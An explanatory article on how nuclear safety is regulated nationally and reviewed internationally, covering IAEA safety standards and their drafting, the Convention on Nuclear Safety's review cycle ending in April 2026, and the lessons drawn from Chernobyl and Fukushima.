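# International nuclear safety standards, conventions and peer review

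## Why nuclear safety is regulated nationally and reviewed internationally

Nuclear safety means keeping the radioactive material in reactors and other nuclear facilities away from people and the environment. More than 400 power reactors run in about thirty countries. In each country, a national authority licenses and inspects the reactors and can order them to shut down. No international body can order a shutdown. Governments set up the Vienna-based International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. The IAEA also publishes safety standards and sends review teams to states that ask for them. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty, governments report to one another on their plants. The companies that run the plants visit each other through a private association.

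### How a reactor releases radioactivity

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium nuclei. Most of the fragments are radioactive, and they stay inside sealed metal tubes of fuel as long as the fuel stays cool. Control rods can stop the splitting within seconds by absorbing the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, but the fragments keep decaying and giving off heat. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts this heat at roughly 7% of the reactor's earlier power at the moment of shutdown, about 2% within an hour and 1% within a day, so a reactor that ran at 1,000 megawatts still gives off about 70 megawatts just after it stops. Water has to carry that heat away for weeks, and the pumps that move the water usually need electricity. The training text *Calculation of Decay Heat* explains that without cooling, the core heats up until the fuel melts. Volatile fragments such as iodine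 and caesium then escape from the fuel, while steam reacts with the hot metal tubes to make hydrogen, which can explode. The wind carries away any radioactive material that escapes both the steel reactor vessel and the building around it.

### The basic terms

Under the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), the top-level document in the Agency's safety standards, the operator, meaning the company or agency that runs the plant, has the prime responsibility for safety. It cannot delegate that responsibility, though its suppliers and contractors may have responsibilities of their own. The regulator is the national authority that sets the requirements, grants the licence and enforces its terms. An operator must satisfy the regulator that the safety measures are adequate before building or starting a plant. The regulator should be independent of the operator, even where both belong to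 the government.

Defence in depth means placing several independent layers of protection between the radioactive material and the public, so that no single failure causes harm. These layers include strong fuel tubes, spare generators, a containment building and an evacuation plan. Their independence matters most, because if one flood can disable both the power supply and its backup, the backup adds no protection against that flood.

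Safety culture is how people in an organisation behave when safety competes with other demands. It covers whether managers are committed to safety, whether each person is accountable for it, and whether staff question what they see instead of assuming all is well. The phrase came into use with the first analyses of the Chernobyl accident.

Soft law means rules that states agree on without a legal duty to follow them, or without a penalty for breaking them, so a treaty can also be soft law. In a peer review, counterparts from elsewhere examine a state, a regulator or a plant and recommend changes, but cannot require them.

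### Why states kept control

Aviation and shipping had binding international safety rules long before nuclear power did. IAEA lawyers found this unsurprising in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), because a nuclear plant, unlike an aircraft or a ship, never leaves the territory of one state. Governments also defended the principle of national responsibility for its own sake. Reactors supplied a growing share of the electricity in some countries, and in a few they had grown out of weapons programmes. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* records that when the IAEA's governing Board discussed a bigger safety programme in 1979, France, West Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom stressed, as they often had before, that national authorities bear the ultimate responsibility for safety. Fischer was a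 senior IAEA official for more than two decades and the Agency published his book, so it is an insider's history, though it is frank about the times when member states turned the Agency down.

Commercial interests also favoured keeping regulation national. Some western European experts resisted the IAEA's 1974 plan for a full set of reactor codes, and there was a suspicion, unfounded in Fischer's view, that the codes would force American standards on the expanding French and German industries. The Agency also tried for years to set up a worldwide system for reporting incidents at plants, but met the objection that the information was confidential or proprietary. A list of repeated faults in one design could have hurt the firm that sold it.

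Liability law gave states another reason to keep regulation national. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make the operator alone liable for an accident and, as a rule, send claimants to the courts of the state where it happened. A government whose courts will hear the claims, and whose budget may have to supplement the operator's insurance, has good reason to want control over licensing. An international inspectorate that approved plants would also share the blame if one failed, making it harder to determine who was responsible for what.

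A nuclear accident in one country can harm its neighbours. Fallout from Chernobyl spread over much of Europe, and governments set such different limits for contaminated food that strawberries considered safe in one country were rejected in another. A serious accident anywhere also affects the prospects of nuclear power everywhere, according to *Strengthening the Global Nuclear Safety Regime* by the International Nuclear Safety Group, a panel of experts that the IAEA convenes. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, which injured nobody, customers worldwide ordered eight plants that year and cancelled fourteen earlier orders. This shared risk is the main reason operators and governments accept outside scrutiny, but it also gives them a reason to keep bad news quiet, and they have done both.

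### From voluntary standards to treaties

The founders of the IAEA intended it to have a stronger role in safety than it has now. Its Statute, which 81 nations approved in 1956, gave the Agency the right to impose its health and safety rules on any project it assisted and to send inspectors to check. Negotiators assumed that the Agency would move and store large amounts of nuclear material and that its rules would spread along with its projects. In 1960 the Board allowed up to two safety inspections a year of each assisted operation, but the Agency never formally appointed a safety inspector. In 1974 the Board decided that the new reactor codes would be recommendations, and in 1976 it replaced routine inspections with advisory missions, which go only where the state agrees.

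Fischer observes that governments with advanced industries kept the IAEA at a distance while nuclear energy prospered and gave it more to do when things went badly. This happened after the accident at Three Mile Island, where the core of one reactor overheated and partly melted on 28 March 1979, without a significant release beyond the containment. Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's Director General, proposed treaties on notifying other countries of an accident and on helping the country where it happened. The Board preferred guidelines, but it accepted more exchange of information and more work on the codes. In 1982 the Agency started its Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART), which examine how a plant is run.

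Chernobyl, in what was then Soviet Ukraine, changed the debate. Early on 26 April 1986, staff at its fourth reactor were testing whether a turbine, as it ran down, could power the safety equipment until the diesel generators started. To keep the reactor going at low power, they withdrew most of the control rods and switched off safety systems, in breach of their own rules. When power began to surge, the operators reinserted the rods, but because of a fault in the rods' design this probably made the surge worse. Within seconds power reached an estimated hundred times its normal level. Two explosions destroyed the reactor, and its graphite caught fire. Of the 134 people who developed acute radiation sickness, 28 died within three months. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year and resettled about 210,000 more from 1990 on.

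Chernobyl is an awkward case for the principle of national responsibility because the Soviet authorities already knew so much about the reactor's faults. Soviet specialists had found the fault in the control rods in 1983, at a reactor of the same type in Lithuania, and accidents at Leningrad in 1975 and at Chernobyl's first unit in 1982 had exposed weaknesses in the design. The authorities did little or nothing about these problems. They had also classified technical information about Three Mile Island, according to the Sakharov Foundation's *Chernobyl*. No outside body had the right to ask questions, and the rest of the world learned of the explosion only two days later.

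Governments then adopted in five months the two treaties they had refused Eklund. Experts drafted them in July and August, and a special session of the IAEA's General Conference approved both in September 1986. Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must warn others of a release that may cross borders and affect their safety. Under the Convention on Assistance, a state asked for help must promptly say whether it can give any, and it may refuse. Neither treaty covers how to build or run a reactor. The same conference repeated that each country is responsible for the safety of its own nuclear activities. The IAEA also planned an expert group for November 1986 to examine whether states might commit to some of the standards as minimum rules. The question of 1974 came up again in those years, and governments again rejected mandatory rules.

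In 1989, plant managers on both sides of the Cold War divide founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) on their own initiative to exchange information and improve how they ran their plants. WANO held its first meeting in Moscow and has its headquarters in London.

A treaty on the safety of the plants themselves took longer. People had suggested one since the 1960s, but governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety only on 17 June 1994, after a 1991 conference in Vienna and two years of preparatory work. It entered into force on 24 October 1996. The drafters limited it to land-based civil power plants, leaving radioactive waste to a related treaty in 1997. They kept the IAEA's codes out of the text because they feared fixing standards that would need frequent revision. That worry was reasonable on technical grounds, but leaving out the codes also spared governments a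 binding set of detailed rules. The drafters called the result an "incentive convention", a term new to international law, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume. States must report on their own compliance and attend meetings where the others question them, and the treaty relies on their common interest in safety rather than on penalties. By March 2005 every state with an operating nuclear power plant had joined.

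Japan was among them when the Fukushima Daiichi plant failed. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, off from the electricity grid. The running reactors shut down as they should, and the diesel generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site and most of the generators. Decay heat melted three reactor cores over the following days, and hydrogen explosions wrecked reactor buildings. Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima, Chernobyl and UN-Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms* reported an early estimate by Japan's regulator that the release to the atmosphere was about 10% of Chernobyl's.

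The Chernobyl accident could be blamed on the secrecy of the Soviet state, which was outside any system of review. Fukushima happened in an open country with long nuclear experience, under the system that governments had built in response to Chernobyl.

The reforms that followed nonetheless kept regulation national and review international. IAEA member states adopted an Action Plan with 12 areas in 2011. An official quoted by the IAEA said the legal area emphasized putting existing treaties into effect and strengthening the rules on liability. European regulators ran "stress tests" of their plants against extreme events in 2011 and 2012. In 2015 the parties to the Convention considered amending it but instead adopted a political statement, the Vienna Declaration. Only the European Union went further in law, through directives under the Euratom treaty that bind its members. A decade after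 the accident, the IAEA (2022) wrote that the ultimate responsibility for safety within a state "rests entirely with that State".

The parts that have built up this way differ considerably in who does the examining and how much outsiders can read. INES, in the last row, is the scale from 0 to 7 on which states rate nuclear events.

| Part of the system | Who is reviewed | By whom | Does it bind? | What is published | What follows a bad finding |
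|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safety standards | Nobody directly; reviewers use them as a yardstick | No reviewer | Only the IAEA's own operations and those it assists | Full text | Nothing, unless national law has adopted the standard |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | States that have joined (Contracting Parties) | The other Contracting Parties, in Country Groups | Yes, without penalties | Many National Reports and a summary of each meeting; the discussions stay confidential | Questions from other states, and pressure to show progress at the next meeting |
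| Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) | A state's regulator and safety law | Regulators from other countries, with IAEA staff | No; by invitation | The report, if the state agrees | Recommendations, and a follow-up mission if the state invites one |
| OSART | The running of a plant | Experts from other countries, with IAEA staff | No; by invitation | The report, if the state agrees | Recommendations, and a letter to the government in glaring cases |
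| WANO peer review | Members' plants | Staff of other operators | Not in law; members accept it on joining | Very little | Private pressure from other operators |
| Early Notification and Assistance Conventions | Nobody; they set duties in an emergency | No reviewer | Yes, without penalties | Whatever the IAEA and the states release | No penalty for a late warning |
| EU stress tests (2011–2012) | Nuclear plants in the EU and some neighbouring states | Operators, then national regulators, then teams from other countries | No; a political agreement | Reports from each stage | National action plans |
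| Euratom directives | EU member states | Regulators from other member states, and the European Commission | Yes | National and peer review reports | The Commission can take the state to the EU's Court of Justice |
| INES | Single events | The state where the event happened | No | The rating | Nothing automatic |

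## How IAEA safety standards are written and adopted

The IAEA issued its first safety standard, on the handling of radioisotopes, in 1958, a year after its founding. *Overview of the IAEA Safety Standards* (Delattre, 2024) lists 134 standards as of March 2024, about a fifth of them under revision. Delattre, who heads the IAEA section that manages the drafting, expected the full set to reach 145. The standards cover every peaceful activity that can expose people to radiation, from running a reactor to shipping a medical source, and their main readers are national regulators. Until the mid-1990s each subject area had its own drafting procedure, and some of the standards were inconsistent with one another. In August 1995 the IAEA presented its Board with a single procedure for all of them.

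### Three tiers

The *Fundamental Safety Principles* (SF-1) sit at the top of the IAEA safety standards. They set a single objective, to protect people and the environment from the harmful effects of ionizing radiation, and ten principles for reaching it. Some assign duties to operators, governments and the leaders of organisations. Others require that an activity do more good than harm, that protection be as high as can reasonably be achieved, and that no individual bear an unacceptable risk. The rest cover protecting future generations, preventing accidents, preparing for emergencies, and reducing exposure to unregulated radiation, such as radon in houses.

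Safety Requirements form the middle tier and use "shall". Some are general, such as those on a state's legal framework, and others apply to one type of facility or activity, such as those on the design of nuclear power plants. Safety Guides, on the lowest tier, use "should" and recommend ways of meeting the Requirements. *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, a guide by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains that users may take equivalent measures instead of those a Safety Guide recommends.

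In the standards, "shall" marks what a state must do to meet the standard, but it does not by itself create a legal obligation. The International Nuclear Safety Group expects states to meet the Fundamentals without exception. It expects new plants to meet the Requirements and existing plants to work towards them over a reasonable and achievable period. It also expects operators to follow a Guide unless they can reach the same level of safety another way.

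### From proposal to approval

Five committees examine the drafts, one each for nuclear, radiation, waste and transport safety and emergency preparedness. The committees sit below the Commission on Safety Standards, whose members are senior national officials appointed by the IAEA's Director General for four years. Any member state can nominate someone to each committee, and under the IAEA's *Terms of Reference of the Safety Standards Committees* these members consult within their own countries and present a national view.

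Tonhauser (2009), then head of the Agency's nuclear law section, explained in *IAEA Technical Standards Setting* that the IAEA's management at first chose a limited number of committee members strictly for their technical competence. It later opened the committees to every state, hoping that more states would then adhere to the resulting standards. The committees work only in English, states normally pay for their own members to attend, and lawyers take no part. A small regulator can therefore have a seat but little say.

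The IAEA's drafting manual, *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020), lists 14 steps and gives a minimum time for each. The table groups these steps.

| Stage | Who decides whether the text goes on | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal for a new or revised standard | IAEA staff, then the committees, then the Commission | 7 months |
| Drafting by IAEA staff and outside experts | The IAEA officer in charge, with colleagues | 2 to 12 months |
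| First review of the draft | IAEA staff, then the committees | 4 months |
| Comment by member states | Nobody; states only send comments | 5 to 7 months |
| Revision and second review | IAEA staff, then the committees | 5 months |
| Editing and endorsement | The Commission | 4 months |
| Approval of Fundamentals and Requirements | The Board of Governors | 3.5 months |
| Publication | IAEA staff | 1 month |

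These minimum times add up to 31.5 to 43.5 months for a Requirements text and 28 to 40 months for a Guide, which the Director General can issue without the Board's approval. The lower figures assume two months of drafting, which the manual allows only for an addendum to an existing standard.

No state has a formal veto at any step. During the comment period, which normally lasts 120 days, a government can object to any sentence. IAEA staff can reject the objection, but they must record in a table how they dealt with each comment, and the committees then check whether they took the comments properly into account. The committees adopt texts by consensus, so a government that holds out can delay a draft or get it reworded. A committee that withholds approval sends the draft back, and the project can end there. The Commission and the Board can also stop a text. Industry bodies and other observers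 may comment, but a member state's comment takes precedence where the two conflict.

Texts have often taken much longer than the minimum time to complete. According to the IAEA, its Board asked in 1995 for one set of principles to replace three separate documents, and drafting meetings began in 2000. The Board approved the resulting document, SF-1, in September 2006. Nuclear security guidance, which has gone through the same process since 2012, can take up to eight years, according to *The Quest for Nuclear Security Standards* (Decker and Rauhut, 2016).

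The Commission wants to speed this up. Rostechnadzor (2025), the Russian regulator, reported that the Commission, at its December 2025 meeting, supported cutting document review from two rounds to one and the comment period from 120 days to 60. It also agreed to review the standards every five years. During the comment period, the IAEA expects each government to consult its own industry and experts and send back a single combined response. ONR, for instance, publishes the drafts on its website and collects comments before the British committee members reply. Large regulators could probably do this in 60 days, but countries with a handful of nuclear staff may stop commenting.

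### When a standard binds

Outside the IAEA's own operations and the projects it assists, a standard is binding only if a government writes it into national law or if a treaty or another international body adopts it.

The adoption of IAEA standards into binding rules has gone furthest in transport. The IAEA's *Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material* are, like its other standards, only a recommendation to member states. But the United Nations' recommendations on dangerous goods take them as the authority on radioactive cargo, as do the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules for air freight and the International Maritime Organization's rules for shipping. European agreements on road and rail transport and a South American agreement on dangerous goods also use them. A government that has accepted the air, sea, road or rail rules therefore has to apply what the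 IAEA wrote, even though it never agreed to be bound by the IAEA.

Radioactive cargo crosses borders, and a carrier could hardly repack a shipment at each one, so governments had a practical reason to accept common transport rules that did not apply to reactors. The binding effect of these rules also seems to draw more people into the drafting, since states and carriers will have to obey the result. In 2009 the transport committee had more than 120 members, while the other committees had about 35 each. Tonhauser attributed the gap to differing interest in the subjects.

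The latest revision shows how slowly even a well-established text changes. In March 2025 the World Nuclear Transport Institute, an industry body, announced in its notice *IAEA Safety Standards* (2025) that the transport and radiation committees had commented on the draft and that it was ready for editing and submission to the Commission. The Commission approved it in December. Because it is a Requirements text, it then needs the Board's approval, and the air, sea and land transport bodies must revise their own rules before the changes bind anyone.

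Tonhauser argued that non-binding texts sometimes do better than treaties. He noted that 94 states had made a political commitment to a 2003 code of conduct on radioactive sources by 2009, while only 10 had joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety over the same period. The comparison is weaker than it looks because all the states with operating nuclear plants had joined the Convention by 2005, leaving few obvious candidates, whereas hospitals and factories use radioactive sources almost everywhere.

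### One requirement, from accident to national code

Engineers design a reactor's safety systems to handle a fixed list of accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe. They must show, using cautious assumptions, that the plant would survive every accident on this list, which is called the design basis. The flood at Fukushima exceeded the plant's design basis.

The IAEA's standard for reactor design, SSR-2/1, includes a category called design extension conditions. These are accidents that are more severe than the design basis or that involve additional failures, such as the loss of both the grid and the emergency diesels, or a melting core. Designers must derive a set of these conditions from engineering judgement, calculations of how particular accidents would unfold and estimates of their probability. They must then plan practicable ways to prevent these accidents or limit the consequences.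 The assumptions can be more realistic than for the design basis, so designers need not add a full extra set of safety systems for every case.

The category of design extension conditions was already in the 2012 edition, which the IAEA had begun to draft before the Fukushima accident, although it is often described as a lesson of that accident. The IAEA added related requirements after Fukushima. The revised edition of 2016 (Rev. 1) requires a margin against natural hazards larger than those the designers assumed. Each reactor on a site must have its own safety features for design extension conditions, and the plant must have connections for mobile equipment such as portable generators. The IAEA amended its requirements for safety assessment at the same time. Its training course on the standards (IAEA, 2025) lists the additions as margins against external events and "cliff edges", where a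 slightly larger hazard causes a sudden jump in damage, along with several facilities on one site, shared resources and human factors during an accident. All of these had mattered at Fukushima, where one wave disabled several reactors.

Poghosyan (2025), in *IAEA Specific Safety Requirements SSR-2/1(Rev.1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, describes three tiers of standards for reactor design: principles, the functional conditions required for safety, and guidance on how to meet them. The IAEA did not publish its Safety Guide on design extension conditions, SSG-88, until 2024, thirteen years after the Fukushima Daiichi accident and eight years after the revised requirement. Until then, regulators had an IAEA technical report, which does not have the status of a standard, and otherwise had to work out for themselves which accidents counted as design extension conditions.

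China's regulator issued a new edition of HAF 102, the national safety code for reactor design, in 2016, without waiting for the guide. The IAEA revised SSR-2/1 the same year, and HAF 102 follows it closely, using the same category of design extension conditions. A "shall" in the IAEA's text is a condition for meeting a voluntary standard, but the corresponding clause in HAF 102 is a legal duty on anyone who wants to build a reactor in China, and the regulator can refuse a licence to an applicant who does not meet it.

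The International Nuclear Safety Group noted that the design standards, including the tightened requirement, are meant primarily for new facilities, and gave this as a reason governments cannot automatically make each new standard law. A country has to decide case by case whether to rebuild parts of an older plant. Fukushima Daiichi, which prompted the tightened requirement, was an old plant, so the requirement did least for reactors of its kind. Other measures, such as the European stress tests, had to address plants already running.

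### States that copy, states that compare and states that go their own way

Countries that buy their first reactor, or that want to build quickly, have the most to gain from copying IAEA standards into their regulations, because they get a tested text without needing decades of regulatory experience of their own. Copying also makes governments wary of frequent changes to the standards. In its long-term plan for the standards, which the Commission approved in May 2025, the IAEA (2025) argues for keeping the texts stable because member states may have written parts of them into their regulations.

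The United Kingdom uses the standards as a benchmark. British inspectors judge plants against the Safety Assessment Principles of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and ONR compared these principles with the IAEA standards when it last reviewed the principles. ONR also benchmarks its more detailed technical guides against the standards. British operators therefore rarely have to deal with an IAEA document directly, though much of the substance reaches them through ONR. Western European regulators also drew on the IAEA texts for their common "reference levels" for reactors.

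The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used its own General Design Criteria since 1971 and has not adopted the IAEA's category of design extension conditions as a general licensing class. After Fukushima, however, it ordered operators of existing plants in 2012 to prepare for a prolonged loss of power and cooling, using equipment such as portable pumps and generators, and it made the order a permanent rule in 2019. On this point, the United States did more for its existing reactors than a state would have done by copying the IAEA's design text and applying it only to new ones. The number of countries that have adopted the IAEA's wording is therefore a poor measure of how safe their reactors are.

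There is little evidence on how widely states use the standards. CSN (2026), the Spanish regulator, stated that most states use them as a benchmark when they write or change their regulations, but gave no figures. "Benchmark" could mean anything from adopting whole chapters to briefly consulting the text before publishing their own. Tonhauser reported that by 2009 the IAEA had helped more than 100 member states draft nuclear legislation. This figure is firmer, but it covers only the help given, not the laws that parliaments passed or how regulators enforced them.

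### Small reactors and the 2025 plan

Differences between national rules matter more when companies want to sell one design in many countries. This is the plan for many small modular reactors, which produce much less power than conventional plants and which factories could build in series. Altering the design for each regulator would remove much of the saving from series production. In 2006 the International Nuclear Safety Group proposed that regulators review new designs together, so that a design found safe in one country would not need substantial changes in the next. It added that this could only work if the countries' requirements were at least similar, and warned that the IAEA's power plant standards were written mostly for existing plants and needed to cover innovative designs.

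Two Safety Guides now address this. The IAEA (2022) proposed one on how to demonstrate the safety of reactors that use innovative technology, and reported that representatives of the United States, Britain and Canada saw a "very timely need" for such work. Member states had until 1 August 2025, about three years after the proposal, to comment on the draft (IAEA, *Draft standards posted for official comment by Member States*). The second review, editing and endorsement were still to come. The other guide, a revision of a 2010 text on licensing, is further along. The IAEA (2026) added an appendix on small modular reactors, and the guide was on the Commission's agenda for approval at its 59th meeting, in 2026.

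The 2025 long-term plan would keep the three tiers and make the technical requirements "technology inclusive" wherever possible, so that they set out what a reactor must achieve without specifying whether water, gas or molten salt cools it. According to ENSI, the Swiss regulator, all 26 countries on the Commission approved the plan, which includes a review of SF-1. CSN (2025) reported that the implementation plan also covers fusion and artificial intelligence as emerging technologies. High-level requirements are easier to agree on and will last longer, but they leave more for each regulator to interpret, and a company that hopes to use one design everywhere needs regulators to interpret them the same way.

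### Does consensus lower the standard?

A standard that needs broad agreement may require only what the least ambitious government already does. This is more likely now that committee members represent their countries; they once sat as individual experts. A government with forty old reactors has an obvious interest in words such as "practicable", which can leave it room to avoid upgrades.

The International Nuclear Safety Group replied that each new standard should draw on the best international practice and set ambitious but realistic objectives, even if common practice in some member states falls short of them. This advice does not prove that drafters worked this way, but the design extension requirement suggests they did, because many reactors operating when the IAEA adopted it had no design extension features in their original design. Governments could accept the requirement because it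 did not oblige them to change those plants. Voluntary standards can therefore be stricter than binding ones, but a government can vote for one in Vienna without changing its own rules.

Drafters of the transport standards know that the text will become binding and still reach agreement, which is partial evidence that governments can agree on binding rules. But transport has few old installations to protect, and every shipper gains from having one set of rules, so the transport standards are little guide to what governments would accept for reactors if those standards were compulsory.

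Delay is the better-documented drawback of consensus. The long-term plan advises against starting a Safety Guide on a new topic until knowledge of it is mature enough, and suggests issuing less formal reports in the meantime. This is sensible if the aim is to keep mistakes out of a text that other countries will copy. Waiting also means the first regulators to license an unfamiliar type of reactor will have to do so without a guide, and the international standard will later be based largely on their decisions.

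## How the Convention on Nuclear Safety reviews its members

The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its parties to account to one another for their nuclear safety at least every three years. By contrast, a government that departs from the IAEA's safety standards seldom has to explain itself to anyone abroad.

### What the parties promise

The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) sets out the obligations in sixteen short articles, several of which concern the regulator. Each party must have national safety rules, a licensing system, inspections and the power to suspend or revoke a licence. It must give its regulator enough authority, expertise, money and staff. It must also keep the regulator's work effectively separate from that of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy, since a ministry that wants more reactors has a reason to overlook their faults. Each party must also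 make sure that operators meet their prime responsibility for safety.

Other articles cover the plants and the people who run them. Organisations whose work directly concerns a plant must give due priority to safety. Each plant must have enough money and trained staff throughout its life, and experts must assess its safety before construction, before start-up and during operation. Emergency plans must cover the site and its surroundings, and the authorities must test them routinely. A party must study the hazards at a proposed site, reassess them when necessary, and consult neighbouring parties that the plant is likely to affect. The design must provide several levels of protection and use technology proven by experience or testing. Once the plant is running, the operator must keep within limits based on the safety analysis, have procedures for accidents and report significant incidents to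 the regulator.

Countries without reactors must also prepare and test emergency plans for their own territory if a nearby accident could affect them, which is why Austria and Luxembourg write reports.

Most articles require a party to take "the appropriate steps" towards a goal, and the party largely decides which steps are appropriate. Another government would therefore find it hard to prove a breach. If two parties disagree about what the treaty means, it only requires them to consult each other at a meeting.

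The Convention's most demanding article covers plants that already existed when a state joined. The state must review them as soon as possible and urgently make all reasonably practicable improvements. If it cannot bring a plant up to the required level, it should plan to shut the plant down as soon as practically possible, though the timing may take into account its energy supply and the social and economic effects. The article uses "shall" for the improvements but only "should" for the shutdown. *Nuclear Safety* (2010), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, found that Russia was still running 11 reactors of the Chernobyl type more than 13 years after the Convention took effect, and that its regulators considered the upgrades adequate. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia did close eight early Soviet-designed reactors, but they did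 so because the European Union made closure a condition of membership.

The Convention covers nuclear power plants and the fuel and waste stores on their sites. A plant leaves the treaty's scope once its operator has permanently removed the fuel from the core and stored it safely, and the regulator has agreed a decommissioning programme. Lithuania reached this point before the 2026 meeting, the first it attended as a country with no nuclear installation in operation, according to *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), an announcement by its regulator, VATESI. New reactor designs also raise a question of scope, and in 2026 the parties agreed that they need to discuss which types of reactor the treaty's definition of a nuclear installation should include.

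### Why the drafters called it an incentive convention

To attract members, the drafters made the Convention on Nuclear Safety an "incentive convention," which relies on common interest instead of penalties. According to GAO, they wanted as many countries as possible to join, especially those in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union with potentially unsafe reactors. Those governments would have had little reason to join a treaty that could condemn their plants.

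Members gain access to one another's reports and to the people who wrote them. Russian officials told GAO that contacts made at review meetings had led Russia and Finland to develop a system for better communication between their plant operators. The reviews also put some pressure on governments, which have a reason to fix obvious faults in their regulators before describing them to foreign regulators. Representatives of China and Pakistan said the Convention had been influential in making their regulators more independent and effective. After questions about its 2008 report, the United States agreed to discuss stricter radiation limits with state governments and plant operators. These accounts come from officials who had reason to speak well of the process, and the United States agreed only to discuss stricter limits, but the examples are specific enough to take seriously.

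The process is also cheap. The IAEA reported spending nearly $118,000 on the 2008 review meeting, and the United States spent roughly $725,000 preparing for and attending it. GAO could not confirm the IAEA's figure or the State Department's share of the U.S. figure, but even several times these amounts would be small compared with the price of a reactor.

### One cycle, from September 2024 to April 2026

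The Tenth Review Meeting took place in Vienna from 13 to 24 April 2026. Preparation began with an organisational meeting of the parties on 5 September 2024. The IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023) describes the procedure. The parties have since revised the document, but the 2026 timetable still matched the 2023 text. At the organisational meeting, the parties elect officers and divide themselves into Country Groups, each of which reviews its own members. No officer serves in the group that includes their own country. In 2026 there were seven groups, each including countries with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none.

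National Reports were due on 1 September 2025. Under the guidelines, each report should be a self-assessment that concentrates on the country's unsolved problems and what it has done about them since the last meeting. The regulator should bring in the operators to help write the report and attend the meeting. Parties also describe how they have responded to the findings of earlier review meetings and of international missions to their regulators and plants.

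The parties then had until 15 December to read one another's reports and post questions on a restricted database. Any party can question any other, even one in a different group. They sent 5,481 questions, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), compared with just over 4,000 for the 2008 meeting. Governments answered 5,246 questions by the 16 March 2026 deadline and 156 late, and left 79 unanswered. Bangladesh, which is building its first nuclear power plant, was one of three parties that did not respond to their questions.

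Before the meeting, each group's rapporteur drafts a Country Review Report on every member from the questions and comments received, and the country concerned can comment on the draft. The groups then meet in parallel for most of the first week. Each country's delegation, normally led by the regulator, gives a short presentation and answers the written questions, and a discussion follows. Under the 2023 guidelines, a party from another group may join the discussion if it has sent substantive questions about that country's report, and otherwise can only watch.

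The group has to agree on the Country Review Report by consensus. The country under review is a member of the group, so it can in principle block a finding about itself. Under the guidelines, the report should also include points of disagreement, which weakens this power.

In the final plenary, the rapporteurs summarise their groups' findings and each party can respond. The parties then adopt a Summary Report, also by consensus. It lists the parties that failed to attend or to submit a report, but under the guidelines it should not name any party when it discusses safety. The 2026 report mentions an unnamed party that had lost control of a nuclear installation through armed conflict, though a footnote includes the initials ZNPP, which stand for the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant in Ukraine. The Summary Report also sets out problems common to several groups, which parties are to cover in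 their next reports. In 2026 these were the shortage of skilled staff, extreme weather, the use of artificial intelligence in safety work, emergency preparedness and unreliable supply chains.

### What the findings mean

The groups sort their findings into four categories. The meanings below are those of the 2023 guidelines.

| Finding | Meaning | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good Practice | A new or revised practice that contributes significantly to safety, that at least one party has proven and few others use, and that similar programmes could adopt | 22 |
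| Area of Good Performance | A commendable practice that a party has carried out effectively, even if others already have it | 207 |
| Challenge | A difficult issue or a demanding task beyond daily work, or a weakness that the party needs to remedy | 164 |
| Suggestion | An action needed to improve how the party carries out its obligations under the Convention | 57 |

Challenges range from replacing a retiring generation of inspectors to a regulator's lack of legal power to fine an operator, so their number is not a count of faults. Countries under review identify many of their own Challenges. Suggestions are the clearest criticism because, by definition, they point to something a party needs to do to carry out the treaty better. The groups made fewer than one Suggestion per party in 2026, when 79 parties presented their reports. That may be because most parties already meet the treaty's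 obligations, which are very general. Delegates may also be reluctant to criticise a government that will be reviewing theirs.

A Challenge or a Suggestion carries some weight because the party has to report three years later on what it did, other parties are invited to comment on its progress, and the next Country Review Report records the result. The Convention provides no other follow-up.

The parties had introduced checklists to help the groups award Good Practices and Areas of Good Performance more consistently, but they acknowledged in the Convention's Summary Report that methods and outcomes still differed between groups. The British regulator, ONR (2026), announced that the UK's report had earned recognition for five areas of "good practice". If ONR used the term in the Convention's sense, the UK received almost a quarter of the 22 Good Practices awarded. The published totals don't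 show whether the British programme deserved all five or its group was more generous than the others.

The meeting instructed its president and vice-presidents to survey how effective the process is, especially the changes made for this cycle. The groups now use the checklists and have shorter sessions for each country, so the survey may show whether saving time has made the reviews less thorough. The next review meeting is in April 2029.

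### Who takes part

As of April 2026 the Convention had 98 parties (97 states and Euratom), and 87 of them attended the review meeting in Vienna. Thirteen parties submitted no report and another 11 submitted theirs late. Eight attended but did not present a report to their group, and 33 parties asked no written questions. The treaty says that each party "shall" report and "shall" attend, so those that did not report or did not attend broke binding obligations. The only visible consequence is that the Summary Report names them.

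The 13 parties that did not submit a report operate no nuclear power plants, and of the 33 that asked no questions, only Mexico does. Operating reactors therefore lose little scrutiny, although China, which has one of the largest nuclear programmes, was among the parties that reported late. The gaps matter more for countries just starting nuclear power programmes. Viet Nam and Kazakhstan, which both plan to build nuclear plants, asked no questions and so missed an easy way to learn from regulators who have dealt with the same problems.

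Low participation also affects the countries that do take part. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Sweden* (2026) lists the 14 members of Sweden's Country Group, of which Hungary, the Netherlands, Russia and Sweden operate reactors. Bahrain and Bolivia did not come to Vienna, and Albania and Angola came but gave no presentation. Those four and Uzbekistan had sent no written questions. Therefore, only about half of the group probably examined Russia's large programme, with any help from parties outside it.

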